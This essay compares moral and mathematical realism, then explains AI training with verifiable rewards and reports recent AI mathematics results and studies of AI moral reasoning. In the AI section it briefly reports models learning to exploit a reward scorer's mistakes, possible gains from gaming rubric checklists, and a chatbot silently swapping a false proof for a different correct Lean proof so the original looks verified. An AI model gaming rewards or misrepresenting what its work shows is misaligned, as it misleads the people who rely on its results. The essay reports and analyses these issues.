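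Clarke-Doane brought these arguments together in his book *Morality and Mathematics* (2020). He thinks people had mostly asserted or denied parity between the two subjects without defending their view, because ethicists and philosophers of mathematics have so little contact. Leng (2022), reviewing the book in *Mind*, agreed that specialisation makes such work difficult and praised him for attempting it. Clarke-Doane's *Précis of Morality and Mathematics* (2024) summarises his conclusion that mathematical beliefs are no better placed than moral ones on self-evidence, proof, empirical support or origin. His argument about origin is largely the one about lions and sensitivity.

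The comparison between moral and mathematical self-evidence is centuries old. The English philosopher Samuel Clarke wrote that a rational person who denies that we should save an innocent man when we can is like someone who understands geometry but denies that a square is double a triangle of equal base and height. Cowie quotes a modern version from Clarke-Doane, who knows of nobody except error theorists who denies that 7 is prime or that burning babies for fun is wrong. The axioms of set theory, by contrast, may mean nothing to a layperson, and experts disagree about some of them.

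This is fair as far as the axioms go, but agreement about simple cases settles many more questions in arithmetic than in ethics. Two people who agree on how to multiply can settle the product of any two numbers they have time to work out. They could also agree that burning babies is wrong and still disagree about the footbridge case.

Clarke-Doane told Columbia News, in *Philosophy Professor Untangles Thorny Matters in His New Book*, that "mathematical problem" is ambiguous. It can mean asking what follows from the axioms, which has one answer once we have chosen a logic. He compares this to asking whether some form of utilitarianism implies that we should kill one person to save five. It can also mean asking which axioms are true, which he compares to asking whether utilitarianism itself is true. In both ethics and mathematics, proof helps us work out what follows from the axioms, but not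 which axioms are true.

He is right about this, but controversial premises matter much more in ethics. The dispute over the continuum hypothesis does not affect everyday mathematics, but utilitarians and their critics disagree about what the surgeon should do with his visitor.

The strongest evidence that mathematics and ethics differ in empirical support comes from how scientists explain their observations. Gilbert Harman observed in 1977 that these explanations typically use mathematical principles but never seem to need moral ones. This is why the indispensability argument seems to support mathematics but not ethics.

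Unlike Field, Clarke-Doane accepts that science cannot do without mathematics. But he denies that experience gives us access to mathematical facts in general, and he argues in *Debunking Arguments* that the indispensability argument doesn't answer Field's question of why mathematicians are reliable. A successful prediction may justify an astronomer's belief in the calculus she used, but it doesn't explain why mathematicians were reliable about calculus in the first place.

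His reply preserves the parity of the two access problems, but it does not remove the support that mathematics gets from science. The mathematics astronomers use seems to have some evidence in its favour that moral principles lack. Higher set theory is a better comparison for ethics, because scientists hardly use it. Hilary Putnam claimed that ordinary scientific practice presupposes values too. If he was right, ethics might also get some support from science, but error theorists would not easily grant this.

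Clarke-Doane concludes that anyone who rejects moral realism because of doubts about how we could know moral facts should reject mathematical realism too. Earlier, in *Moral Epistemology* (2012), he went further, saying that the differences between the subjects, if anything, favour moral realism. He still thinks that one kind of realism could be true without the other. In his view, questions about what to do demand a single answer, while both sides in a dispute about axioms might be right.

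### Berry's numbers without 17

Berry (2018), in *(Probably) Not Companions in Guilt*, defends people who accept mathematical realism and reject moral realism. She argues that they have a promising way to explain mathematical knowledge, based on knowledge of logic, and that moral realists have no equally promising way to explain moral knowledge.

She starts from the idea that mathematicians are largely free to choose what they study. They could investigate the whole numbers with 17 left out, with a new rule that 10 + 7 is 13. The subject would be dull, but their theorems would be just as true of it as ordinary theorems are of ordinary numbers. According to several popular philosophies of mathematics, nearly every logically coherent description of a structure gives mathematicians something to be right about. A mathematical realist therefore has to explain how mathematicians avoid incoherent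 descriptions and work out what follows from coherent ones, but not how we found the one correct structure.

Moral realists cannot say that nearly every coherent morality is right about something. Like most readers of the Moral Twin Earth thought experiment, they hold that we and the twins cannot both be right. They think even a perfectly coherent paperclip maker would have a mistaken morality. So they have to explain why, out of all the coherent moralities, we ended up with the true one.

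Berry also has to explain how we know which descriptions are coherent. In her deliberately simplified account, people start with ordinary knowledge of physical things, and experience then corrects their ideas of what is possible in two ways.

Experience can show people that something they doubted is possible. For example, you might doubt that three relations could hold among some people in a certain complicated pattern. If I show you that friendship, being a nephew and having served together in the military form exactly this pattern in the Swedish royal family, you will have to admit that the pattern is possible.

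Experience can also give people a reason to think something is impossible. Suppose a man believes that nine people could each order a different sundae by choosing from three toppings. Each topping is either on or off, so there are only 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, and he will never see a ninth. He could propose a special law about sundaes, but he would need similar laws for coin tosses, planets and poems. It is much simpler to conclude that three yes-or-no properties of any kind allow only eight combinations.

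People can then look for general principles that explain these results and apply them to collections they will never observe, including infinite ones. A critic might compare this to studying birds in New Mexico and drawing conclusions about birds in Canada. Berry accepts the comparison. If explorers found birds on an unknown island, we would expect the birds to breathe oxygen, but we would be less sure of the details. Similarly, mathematicians have fewer beliefs about very large infinite sets than about whole numbers, and they hold those beliefs less confidently.

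This account has an advantage over Quine's because, on this account, experience supports general ways of reasoning and not just the mathematics that scientists use. It can therefore cover mathematics that nobody applies or that physicists only found a use for later. It also fills the gap left by Joyce's lion example. Someone who can reason reliably about what is possible for lions, sundaes and coins has made a start on reasoning about what is possible for anything, which on Berry's view is most of what mathematical knowledge requires.

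The weakest point in Berry's account is the word "coherent". She needs it to mean more than "free of contradiction", because a consistent system can still contain a false axiom about the whole numbers. Her stronger notion relies on second-order logic, which lets us generalise about all collections of numbers and so rule out every structure except the intended one. But no mechanical procedure can list everything that follows from axioms in this logic, which makes it harder to explain how we know what follows from them. Berry says that extending her account to second-order logic is not trivial, and she only sketches how one might do it.

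A moral realist could try to copy Berry's strategy by showing that wicked people are incoherent, as Kant, his followers and Gewirth have tried to do. Berry considers this project far more controversial than its mathematical counterpart, and thinks the work on it since 1781 has done little to change that. She also doubts that a looser appeal to practical reason would help. Evolution could plausibly have made us good at finding means to our ends, but it is harder to see why that skill should make us good at detecting how we ought to treat other people.

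Berry claims only that, given the present state of research, it is reasonable to be more hopeful about solving the access problem for mathematics than for morality. She allows that the moral problem may have a solution with no mathematical counterpart, and that the popular philosophies of mathematics she relies on may be mistaken. Her claim seems right, and it is enough to show that being a realist about mathematics but not about morality is not inconsistent.

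Clarke-Doane's position has moved closer to Berry's. In *Morality and Mathematics Book Review* (2023), Berry warned that readers of his earlier papers might be shocked by the book. In the book, he accepts that we can plausibly solve the access problem for mathematics by treating rival systems as equally correct, and that traditional moral realists cannot use this solution. They then share the problem only with people who think there is a single true theory of sets, who have to explain how we could have found it.

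### Cowie's objection and reasons for belief

Many recent companions-in-guilt arguments use reasons for belief instead of mathematics. Error theorists often object that moral reasons would have to apply to people whatever they want. Reasons for belief seem to do the same. If an engineer's tests show that a bridge is unsafe, she has a reason to believe that it is unsafe, however much she would like to open it. Terence Cuneo gave an influential version of the argument in 2007:

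1. If the moral error theory is true, then an error theory about reasons for belief is also true.
2. The error theory about reasons for belief is false.
3. So the moral error theory is false.

Line 2 looks hard to deny, since without reasons for belief nobody would have a reason to believe the error theory. But Jonas Olson and Bart Streumer deny it, saying that there can be strong evidence for a theory even if nobody has a reason to believe it. Other critics reject line 1. David Papineau compares the claim that you ought to believe something to the claim that you ought to move your queen, which is true by the standards of chess but has no authority over someone who doesn't care about winning.

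Cowie (2014) argued in *Why Companions in Guilt Arguments Won't Work* that the two premises are in tension, and he drew an analogy with the indispensability of mathematics to science. Suppose I believe in numbers because physicists can't do without them. That supports my belief in numbers, but moral facts may lack this support, so it also weakens the claim that numbers and moral facts are companions.

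In 2016 Cowie developed his criticism into a dilemma about whether a reason for belief is just evidence, something that makes the belief more likely to be true. If it is, reasons for belief are not mysterious and no longer resemble moral reasons. If it isn't, error theorists can reject reasons for belief and keep the evidence, as Olson and Streumer do. The dilemma mainly affects the version of the strategy that concerns reasons for belief, although Cowie presented it as a general argument against the strategy. It depends on being able to replace reasons with evidence, and nobody defends mathematical claims, such as that 7 is prime, by treating numbers as a kind of evidence. Cowie's later work on debunking supports the parity between morality and mathematics.

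Ramon Das replied that companions-in-guilt arguments are not incoherent in general. He thought the real disagreement was about whether reasons for belief apply to people regardless of their aims, and argued that they do if moral reasons do. Richard Rowland argued that, unless both kinds of reason are unproblematic anyway, they are the same basic relation, connecting a fact to a belief in one case and to an action in the other. If they are the same relation, anyone who accepts that the engineer has a reason to believe the bridge is unsafe cannot reject moral reasons just because they apply to people regardless of what those people want.

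Evidence is harder to separate from reasons than the error theorists need it to be. Cowie himself notes that if we define a reasonable belief as one that is likely to be true, we must say how likely it has to be. The obvious answer, "likely enough that one may believe it", brings back the kind of permission the definition was supposed to eliminate.

Das's general reply seems correct, because we can be more certain of a claim than of any argument against it, even if we have no special defence of the claim. Most people know that 7 is prime and have no idea how to answer Field. But when somebody offers a special defence of mathematics, such as Berry's, we have to ask whether moral realists can use it too. If they can't, the defence strengthens line 2 but weakens line 1.

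Even a sound argument of this type answers only the objection it addresses. Wittwer, in *Moral Error Theory, Explanatory Dispensability and the Limits of Guilt*, thinks the strategy offers limited help against the objection that we can explain everything we observe without moral facts. Joyce argues more broadly that the case for the error theory consists of several connected arguments, so finding a companion for one is not enough. Cowie concluded in 2018 that attempts to establish companionship have often been at least as complicated and controversial as the arguments they were meant to defeat.

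### What success would leave open

Cowie and Rowland acknowledge that if a moral realist found a companion for every objection, this would show that the objections fail without showing which of their premises are false. It also wouldn't show which moral views are correct. A slave owner in 1800 could have used the argument against a sceptic just as well as an abolitionist could, since both claimed to have moral knowledge.

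Two people can agree that moral knowledge is as respectable as mathematical knowledge and still have no agreed way to settle cases like the footbridge, where they disagree about whether to push a man to his death to save five others. Mathematicians who have answered the sceptic can still check their theorems with proofs and calculations, and may discover that one is false.

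## Could rival moralities be equally correct, as rival geometries are?

People who disagree about the footbridge usually assume that at least one of them is wrong. Until the nineteenth century, most mathematicians assumed there was only one correct geometry. Mathematicians now study several that seem to contradict one another, and regard them all as correct. If morality is similar, both sides of the footbridge dispute could be right.

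### Triangles on a plane and on a globe

In Euclid's geometry, the angles of every triangle add up to 180 degrees. On a globe, a triangle can run from the North Pole straight down to the equator, a quarter of the way round the equator, and straight back to the pole. Each corner is a right angle, so the angles add up to 270 degrees.

Euclid's theorem is about straight lines on a flat plane, and the sides of the triangle on the globe are the shortest routes along a curved surface, so the triangle is not a counterexample. Each geometry is true of its own kind of line. Any contradiction in the geometry of the globe would also give us one in Euclid's, because a sphere is an object in Euclidean space and we can restate any claim about its surface in Euclid's terms.

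Hyperbolic geometry conflicts with Euclid's parallel postulate. According to the postulate, if two lines cross a third and the interior angles on one side add up to less than 180 degrees, the two lines eventually meet on that side. Given Euclid's other axioms, this implies that for any line and any point not on it, exactly one line through the point never meets the first line. In hyperbolic geometry there are many such lines.

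We can picture this by treating the inside of a circle as the whole plane and its chords as the lines. Distances need a special definition that puts the rim infinitely far away. Given a chord and a point not on it, we can draw many chords through the point that miss the first one. Any contradiction in hyperbolic geometry would then be a contradiction about chords in Euclid's geometry.

Which geometry fits physical space is an empirical question. Einstein's general relativity implies that space near a massive body is not exactly Euclidean, and astronomers have confirmed many of the theory's predictions. Euclid's theorem about triangles survived because, as pure mathematics, it is not about physical space. Clarke-Doane argues in *Objectivity and Evaluation* that if we ask whether the parallel postulate is true as pure mathematics, we can learn only which kind of line we were talking about.

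### One universe of sets or many?

Pluralists think many rival systems in a field are equally correct, each about its own subject matter. Hardly anyone objects to pluralism about geometry, but pluralism about sets is controversial. In *The set-theoretic multiverse*, Hamkins (2011) rejects the universe view, on which there is a single universe of sets and the continuum hypothesis is either true or false in it. On his multiverse view, there are many concepts of set, each with its own universe, and the hypothesis is true in some universes and false in others.

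In *Is the dream solution to the continuum hypothesis attainable?* (2012), Hamkins compares the continuum hypothesis to a light switch. Set theorists can use forcing to extend any universe of sets to a larger one where the hypothesis holds, and then extend that to one where it fails. He thinks their detailed knowledge of how to do this already answers the question, so they should stop hoping for a new axiom that settles it. Hamkins is still a realist about sets, because he thinks all these universes exist. According to *Hierarchical Multiverse of Sets* (2023), Mark Balaguer went further and argued that pluralism follows whether or not mathematical objects exist.

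*From geometry to geology* (2016) argues that the orthodox view cannot easily explain how comfortably set theorists move between universes. But someone who believes in a single universe can accept everything set theorists know about forcing and treat the other universes as useful models built inside the real one, just as we can build a hyperbolic plane from the chords of a circle and still believe the circle lies in a Euclidean plane. *Higher-Order Platonism and Multiversism* (2023) also notes that we can describe Hamkins's multiverse only from the point of view of a particular model. Set theorists' practice therefore seems compatible with both views, and the best argument for pluralism is that it would help explain mathematical knowledge.

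### How pluralism would ease the access problem

If only one universe of sets is real, set theorists could easily have chosen the wrong axioms, and no contradiction would have revealed the mistake. For example, ZFC neither proves nor refutes that a larger infinite set always has more subsets than a smaller one. The principle sounds obvious, and Hamkins suggests that set theorists could easily have come to see it as basic. They might then have been wrong on the universe view, but on the multiverse view they would have been right about a different universe.

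In *Realism, Objectivity and Evaluation*, Clarke-Doane reports that even Field accepts this as an answer to the access problem. J. C. Beall compared the strategy to making a target bigger so it is easier to hit.

Pluralists have to say that there are set-like things as well as sets, which Clarke-Doane calls "shmets", and that each consistent theory is true of its own objects. Eklund (2020) points out in *The Normative Pluriverse* that they can't simply say every consistent theory is true, because two consistent theories can make opposite claims about the same sets.

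Mathematicians would still need to know which theories are consistent, and pluralists have trouble explaining how they could. A pluralist about arithmetic would have to say that even Peano arithmetic with the added axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" is correct about its own numbers, which makes it unclear what "consistent" means. Clarke-Doane (2024), in *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath*, therefore makes an exception for arithmetic. He imagines a computer searching for a proof of 0 = 1 from Peano's axioms. Whether it would ever find one does not seem to depend on anyone's choice of concepts. So pluralists still have to explain how we know facts about whole numbers.

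### "Ought" and "ought*"

Pluralism may be even easier to defend about morality than about mathematics. People can doubt that sets exist, but hardly anyone doubts that some acts produce the most welfare or that some acts comply with a given list of duties. Suppose, as in the Moral Twin Earth thought experiment, that "ought" refers to what produces the most welfare, and that "ought*", a word used in a similar way, refers to what the duties require. If Ann is on a footbridge and can save five people from a trolley only by pushing a man into its path, she ought to push him and she ought* not to. Both claims are true, and they don't contradict each other.

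Clarke-Doane thinks several moral realists, including Boyd and Scanlon, have to accept something like this. Boyd's theory lets our word and the twins' refer to different properties. Scanlon holds that any well-defined and coherent way of talking can be true if it doesn't conflict with other subjects, such as science.

In geometry, there is nothing left to ask once we know that the parallel postulate is true of Euclidean lines and false of hyperbolic ones. But Ann could know that pushing is right by one morality and wrong by another, and still have to decide whether to push. A linguist could tell her which property the English word "ought" refers to, but that would not settle her decision either. Clarke-Doane calls this the New Open Question Argument. He goes further than Moore, arguing that someone can know that an act is good and still wonder whether to do it.

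1. If Ann's remaining question is about a fact, the fact is either descriptive or normative.
2. It is not descriptive, because she can know every descriptive fact and still wonder what to do.
3. If it is normative, it concerns some normative property, such as what she has most reason to do. But there is a rival property, what she has most reason* to do, and she can wonder which of them to follow.
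4. So her question is not about a fact. It is the question of what to do, and she answers it by deciding.

Clarke-Doane also appeals to a rule of logic called weakening, by which a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when we add more. If Ann's knowing that she ought to push settled her question, it would still settle it after she learned that she ought* not to. It doesn't, so he concludes that this knowledge never settled the question. He admits that the rule doesn't strictly apply, because a decision is not a proposition, and I think this is a serious gap in the argument. Someone who knows only about the nine o'clock train may have settled which train to catch. Hearing about a better one at ten can reopen the question without showing that it was never settled.

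Eklund asks what "settle" means here. If a question is settled when a person is moved to act, Clarke-Doane's conclusion is not new, since many philosophers already accept that someone can know what she ought to do without being moved to do it. If it is settled when she reaches the end of her reasoning, the last step can be "I ought to push". If Clarke-Doane means that no fact *properly* settles the question, he is using a normative word, and he thinks all such words have rivals.

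### Realism and objectivity

Clarke-Doane distinguishes realism from objectivity, though philosophers often use "realist" and "objective" almost interchangeably. Realism requires only that there be facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks. A subject is objective, he told Columbia News, if only one side in a disagreement can be right.

Realism is then true of pure geometry, but pure geometry is not objective, since there are independent facts about both kinds of line. Clarke-Doane compares this to relativity, in which whether two events are simultaneous depends on the frame of reference, but the answer for each frame is a plain fact. A subject can also be objective without realism being true of it. In a review of Clarke-Doane's book, Michael Bevan and Alexander Paseau note that a moral error theorist gives exactly one answer, "no", to every question about whether something is wrong.

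Clarke-Doane concludes that practical questions are objective but that realism about them is false. Ann can't settle her question by saying that pushing is right in one sense and wrong in another, because she can only do one thing. He adds that if facts did settle practical questions, there might be too many facts to give a single answer. In this sense he thinks realism and objectivity are in tension.

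The weak point is the move from "Ann can only do one thing" to "there is one right answer". Eklund calls the first claim forced uniqueness and says it is far from the idea that one choice is correct whatever anyone thinks. Someone at the cinema can only sit in one seat, but nobody thinks there must be one correct seat. Berry's review similarly agrees that Ann has to take a stand, but asks why this should commit her to thinking that her choice is specially fitting. If it doesn't, pluralism might still answer the access problem for morality. Clarke-Doane therefore calls practical questions objective in a much weaker sense than most moral realists want.

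### Could one "ought" be privileged?

Many realists would reply that the real "ought" matters more than its rivals. This is plausible for some rivals. Eklund, for example, invents "ought+", which means the same as "ought" except that nobody ever ought+ to help someone cross the street on a Thursday. The existence of this property shouldn't trouble anyone deciding what to do.

Eklund thinks a serious rival to our "ought" must have the same normative role, meaning that people use it in the same way to guide and criticise action. McPherson's review of Eklund's 2017 book, *Choosing Normative Concepts*, illustrates this with a character called Bad Guy, whose community has such a concept, "ought*". When we tell him that he ought not to have done something, he replies that he ought* to have done it. He can match each of our criticisms with one of his own, and neither side says anything false. McPherson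 calls this symmetry alarming.

Bad Guy's alternative normative concepts are a problem for what Eklund calls ardent realists, who think that reality itself favours some ways of acting. They have to say that our concepts are privileged over his. In *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*, Eklund (2026) argues that it is hard even to say what this means. If "privileged" is a normative word, roughly meaning that we ought to use these concepts, Bad Guy can say that his are privileged*, using his own counterpart of the word. If it is a descriptive word, such as "fundamental in physics", it is unclear why being privileged should matter to someone deciding what to do.

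A realist could instead deny that Bad Guy's concept is possible. If a word's role in guiding action determines what it refers to, any word with the same role as "ought" refers to the same property. Eklund treats this idea in his book as the ardent realist's best hope, but it is hard to see how such a role could determine a single property. Schroeter and Schroeter, in *Bad News for Ardent Normative Realists?*, argue that we should reject the idea. McPherson (2018), in *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity*, argues that it would do nothing to secure ardent realism anyway. In his review of the book, he also complains that Eklund dismisses a central alternative, an appeal to genuinely normative properties, in a single paragraph.

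Eklund doubts there is a good solution, and suspects there may be no further question about which concepts are right. But he also gives an example that makes this hard to accept. Suppose a powerful group had introduced the word "right" to mean whatever it suited them to have everyone else do. People could know objective facts about what was "right" in that sense, but would have little reason to be guided by them.

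### Is moral pluralism coherent?

Sarah McGrath suggested that "ought" may have no possible rivals. Some philosophers think the same of consciousness, since it is hard to imagine something having a property very like consciousness without being conscious. Clarke-Doane replies that his argument doesn't need actual rivals. He thinks we should help a drowning child even if, impossibly, helping weren't good. We can therefore ask whether to consult moral properties at all, or only ordinary facts, such as that the child is drowning.

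McGrath accepts that people may base their decisions on such ordinary facts, and proposes that moral theories could explain why those facts are reasons to help. Clarke-Doane objects that ethics would then be no more practical than sociology. This objection seems too quick, because a good explanation of why we should help the child could also guide us in harder cases.

Berry's reply is simpler. She suggests that anyone who understands "ought" and sincerely accepts that she ought to push will intend to push, unless she is conflicted or weak-willed. On this view, if Ann hears about "ought*" and hesitates, she is reconsidering whether she ought to push, not whether to do what she ought. This is a natural description of how people deliberate. But if accepting an "ought" claim requires an intention, accepting it seems to involve more than knowing a fact, which is close to Clarke-Doane's argument.

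He does agree that pluralism about what to do makes no sense, because we can only do one thing. Eklund thinks it is unprincipled to exempt this one question from pluralism. If a judgement about what to do is anything less than a decision, there could be a rival judgement about what to do*. If it is a decision, it is unsurprising that facts alone don't settle it.

### Choosing axioms is practical too

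Ramon Das objected that mathematics and ethics are more alike than Clarke-Doane allows. Even if every consistent set theory is true of something, set theorists still have to decide which concept of set to use, and pluralism doesn't settle that choice. Clarke-Doane accepts this but replies that people expect moral facts, unlike mathematical facts, to settle what to do. He therefore counts it as a failure when moral facts can't.

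Das's point holds for choices about research, but those choices have different consequences from choices about how to act. A set theorist can assume the continuum hypothesis in one paper and its denial in the next, and colleagues who prefer different axioms can work separately. But if Ann thinks she should push the man and a bystander thinks she shouldn't, they can't both get their way, even if they agree about everything that "ought" and "ought*" imply.

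## Why has AI advanced faster where answers can be checked?

A program can check a multiplication or a Lean proof by itself, so AI developers can run it millions of times and use the results for training. They have nothing comparable for moral arguments, such as those about the footbridge problem, because somebody has to judge whether each argument is any good.

### Training with verifiable rewards

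A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training makes the attempts that scored well more likely. When the score comes from a program that checks the answer, this is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A typical round goes like this:

1. The model gets a problem with a known answer, such as how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. The answer is 40.
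2. It writes eight solutions, which differ because it picks its words partly at random.
3. A program reads the last line of each solution and gives 1 point for 40 and 0 for anything else.
4. Suppose two solutions are right. The average score is 0.25, so the right ones are 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below it.
5. Training adjusts the model so that the words of the right solutions become more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these differences.

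Over many thousands of problems, habits that tend to lead to right answers become more common, even if nobody taught them. A problem helps only if the model solves it sometimes but not always. If all eight attempts at a problem are right, or all eight are wrong, none scores above the average and the model learns nothing from them.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a well-known example in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company trained a model this way without first showing it worked solutions, and the model's score on a hard American school competition rose from about 16% to over 70%. DeepSeek decided against a second neural network as the scorer because a model in large-scale training can learn to exploit such a scorer's mistakes.

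A program that checks only the final answer can reward bad reasoning. The faulty argument that √12 is irrational would get full marks, because its conclusion is true. A proof assistant such as Lean avoids this problem by checking the proof itself. The developer supplies a statement in Lean's language, the model writes a proof, and the proof scores 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 if it doesn't. Nobody has to know the answer in advance, so this also works for unsolved problems. Google DeepMind trained its AlphaProof system on formal statements like these, and in 2024 it solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad.

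A worthless proof can still get full marks if the statement is mistyped, but this is a much smaller weakness than a human grader's preference for confident prose.

The check is useful after training too. A model can produce thousands of flawed proofs of a theorem, and mathematicians can ignore those that Lean rejects. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* gives this as the reason mathematicians can trust a result that a model helped find.

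### From school competitions to open problems

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard problems with answers that a program can check. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, launched its hardest level, Tier 4, in July 2025, and the best model then solved about 5% of the 50 problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

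The two scores come from slightly different tests. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) is a corrected set of 43 problems, part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. An automatic check is reliable only if its answer key is correct, but the errors can't explain most of the rise. Even if 42% of the problems in the original Tier 4 set had errors, a model as good as Astra should have scored far above 5% on that set.

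By then, AI companies were also trying open problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that an internal system had proved it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI ran many copies of the model in groups, asking some groups to prove that fluids always stay smooth and others to prove that they don't. The successful group, which had about 10,000 copies working at once, found the proof about 88 hours after the first copies started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it.

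OpenAI did not describe in its announcement how it trained the model. Verifiable rewards probably helped, given how well they work on competition problems, but a larger model or the enormous amount of computing might also have helped.

### What outsiders have confirmed

Mathematicians disagree about how much the Navier–Stokes result settles. Many care most about whether the breakdown can happen without an outside force, but OpenAI's proof uses a force designed to cause it, according to *אחרי סערת OpenAI*, a report in the Israeli newspaper Globes. The prize rules include a version with a force, though Howlett calls this a controversial loophole in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize.

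A separate problem is that the Lean code and the paper OpenAI published alongside it contain different arguments, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. In one lemma, for example, the paper bounds a function using four more derivatives (repeated rates of change) of another function than of the first. The closest theorem in the code needs five, so it is weaker. The code therefore supports the main theorem but does not guarantee that the paper's proof is correct. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong.

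They also show how easily this can happen, using the claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a false proof, which said that the expression equals (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². It doesn't, because at *x* = 0 the expression is 1 and the product is −1. They asked for the same argument in Lean, but the chatbot returned a correct proof based on the true factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Lean accepted it, and a user who saw only that Lean had accepted a proof could have thought the original was correct.

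Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that the team noticed the mismatch in the Navier–Stokes proof only after two weeks of detailed checking, and that OpenAI confirmed the mismatch. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

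Even within one result, the part that Lean checked was more reliable than the explanation that people read, which didn't have to pass any automatic test.

Later results have had a similar reception. By the time OpenAI released its 722 papers in October, more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of mathematics' highest honours, had published an open letter. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* describes the letter as a warning that the rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics. On 26 October OpenAI announced that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Five physicists convened by OpenAI accepted the proof on 10 November. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the physicists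 checked whether the Lean statement matched the problem, but did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not published.

Levent Alpöge produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. According to Globes, Andrew Sutherland of MIT and at least three other mathematicians ran the Lean check successfully. James Maynard of Oxford said he was 98 or 99% certain that the proof was correct, but Alpöge said he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out. Reports disagree about whether outsiders have confirmed that the formal statement matches the Riemann Hypothesis. An earlier article in Mint said that two groups had certified it, but Hindustan Times wrote in late November that nobody outside the team had yet reported doing so.

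On the same day as the Riemann proof, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster claimed a Navier–Stokes breakdown with no outside force, the version most mathematicians wanted. The claim depends on a numerical calculation that they had not yet released, and Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that nobody outside the team had checked it.

### Measuring moral and philosophical reasoning

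No one has a verified answer to the footbridge case, so researchers have had to measure other things. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to rate moral advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. These ratings measure how advice strikes ordinary readers. A model could score well by writing clearly or by telling people what they already believe, even if its advice were wrong.

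*MoReBench* (Chiu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring quality. It contains 1,000 moral scenarios, and experts wrote over 23,000 criteria for what good reasoning about them should include or avoid, such as noticing a consideration or weighing a trade-off. A model can get credit for careful reasoning even if the grader would have decided differently. But it could also mention everything on the list and still weigh it badly, and the criteria are only as good as the experts' views about what matters. Models' results on existing tests of mathematics, coding and science did not predict how well they did on MoReBench.

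Another approach is to look for inconsistency. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports that, of several models tested on moral dilemmas, most were biased towards answering "no", so their advice changed with the wording of the question. If Ann asks whether to report a colleague, a model with this bias might say no, and it might also say no if she asks whether to keep quiet. She can't follow both answers, so this check doesn't depend on any grader's moral opinions, although a consistent model could still be wrong.

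All three studies tested models that are now out of date, so they are better evidence about the methods than about what current systems can do. For current systems, we mostly have impressions. In the essay *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger who was visiting the research organisation Forethought, ranks current models below doctoral students in philosophy but above most undergraduates. That sounds plausible, but it is one reader's judgement.

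Developers can also train models on criteria like MoReBench's. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues had a second model mark each answer against a checklist and used the total as the reward. On medical questions, this worked better than asking the second model for a single overall rating. But the medical test also used checklists, written by doctors, so part of the gain may come from learning to satisfy checklists. Doctors can at least find out whether advice helps patients, and change the checklist if it doesn't.

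Moral philosophers have no such outcome to consult. A checklist for the footbridge case might give one point for mentioning the five lives and one for mentioning that the man would be used as a means. An answer could score full marks whether it favoured pushing or not. If the people writing the checklist added a point for concluding that pushing is wrong, they would be training the model to agree with them.

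### Dai's prediction

Wei Dai has warned for several years that AI systems could be especially bad at philosophy. Training needs either a lot of data or feedback that is quick and easy to get, and he thinks philosophy has neither. He also thinks people don't understand how philosophers make progress, which makes it hard to teach a machine to do the same. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), he complained that hardly anyone else was working on the problem.

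In his worst case, AI systems would slow philosophy down because they would be better at making bad ideas convincing than at finding good ones. The studies above can't confirm this prediction. If nobody can measure philosophical progress well, it will be hard to show that AI is falling behind in philosophy. But the predicted cause is real, since mathematicians have automatic checks that moral philosophers lack.

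However, scientists must wait for experiments, whereas philosophers mostly need to think, and a large number of AI systems could do that very quickly. Bentham's Bulldog gives this as a reason to expect any philosophical progress to be fast, and Dai has acknowledged the possibility, but speed helps only if the thinking goes in the right direction.

A commenter on Dai's 2023 post argued that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality, and that he would learn more philosophy by building a company than by thinking in isolation. Mathematicians are an exception to the first claim, but only because they can check each step, so their success gives little reason to expect that people can reason as far in ethics.

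### Williamson's view of philosophy

Timothy Williamson, a former professor of logic at Oxford, thinks philosophy is much less unusual than Dai supposes. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026), a LessWrong post, summarises his view that philosophy, like mathematics, is a science but not a natural science. On this view, philosophy differs from other sciences no more than they differ from one another, and a theoretical physicist may have more in common with a philosopher than with an experimental physicist. Philosophy also advances through small contributions from thousands of people rather than through leaps by a few visionaries.

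The post draws two conclusions about AI from this. If philosophers use much the same methods as scientists, a system that can do science should be able to do philosophy. And if progress comes in small steps, many copies of a system could work on different problems at once, as OpenAI's did on Navier–Stokes.

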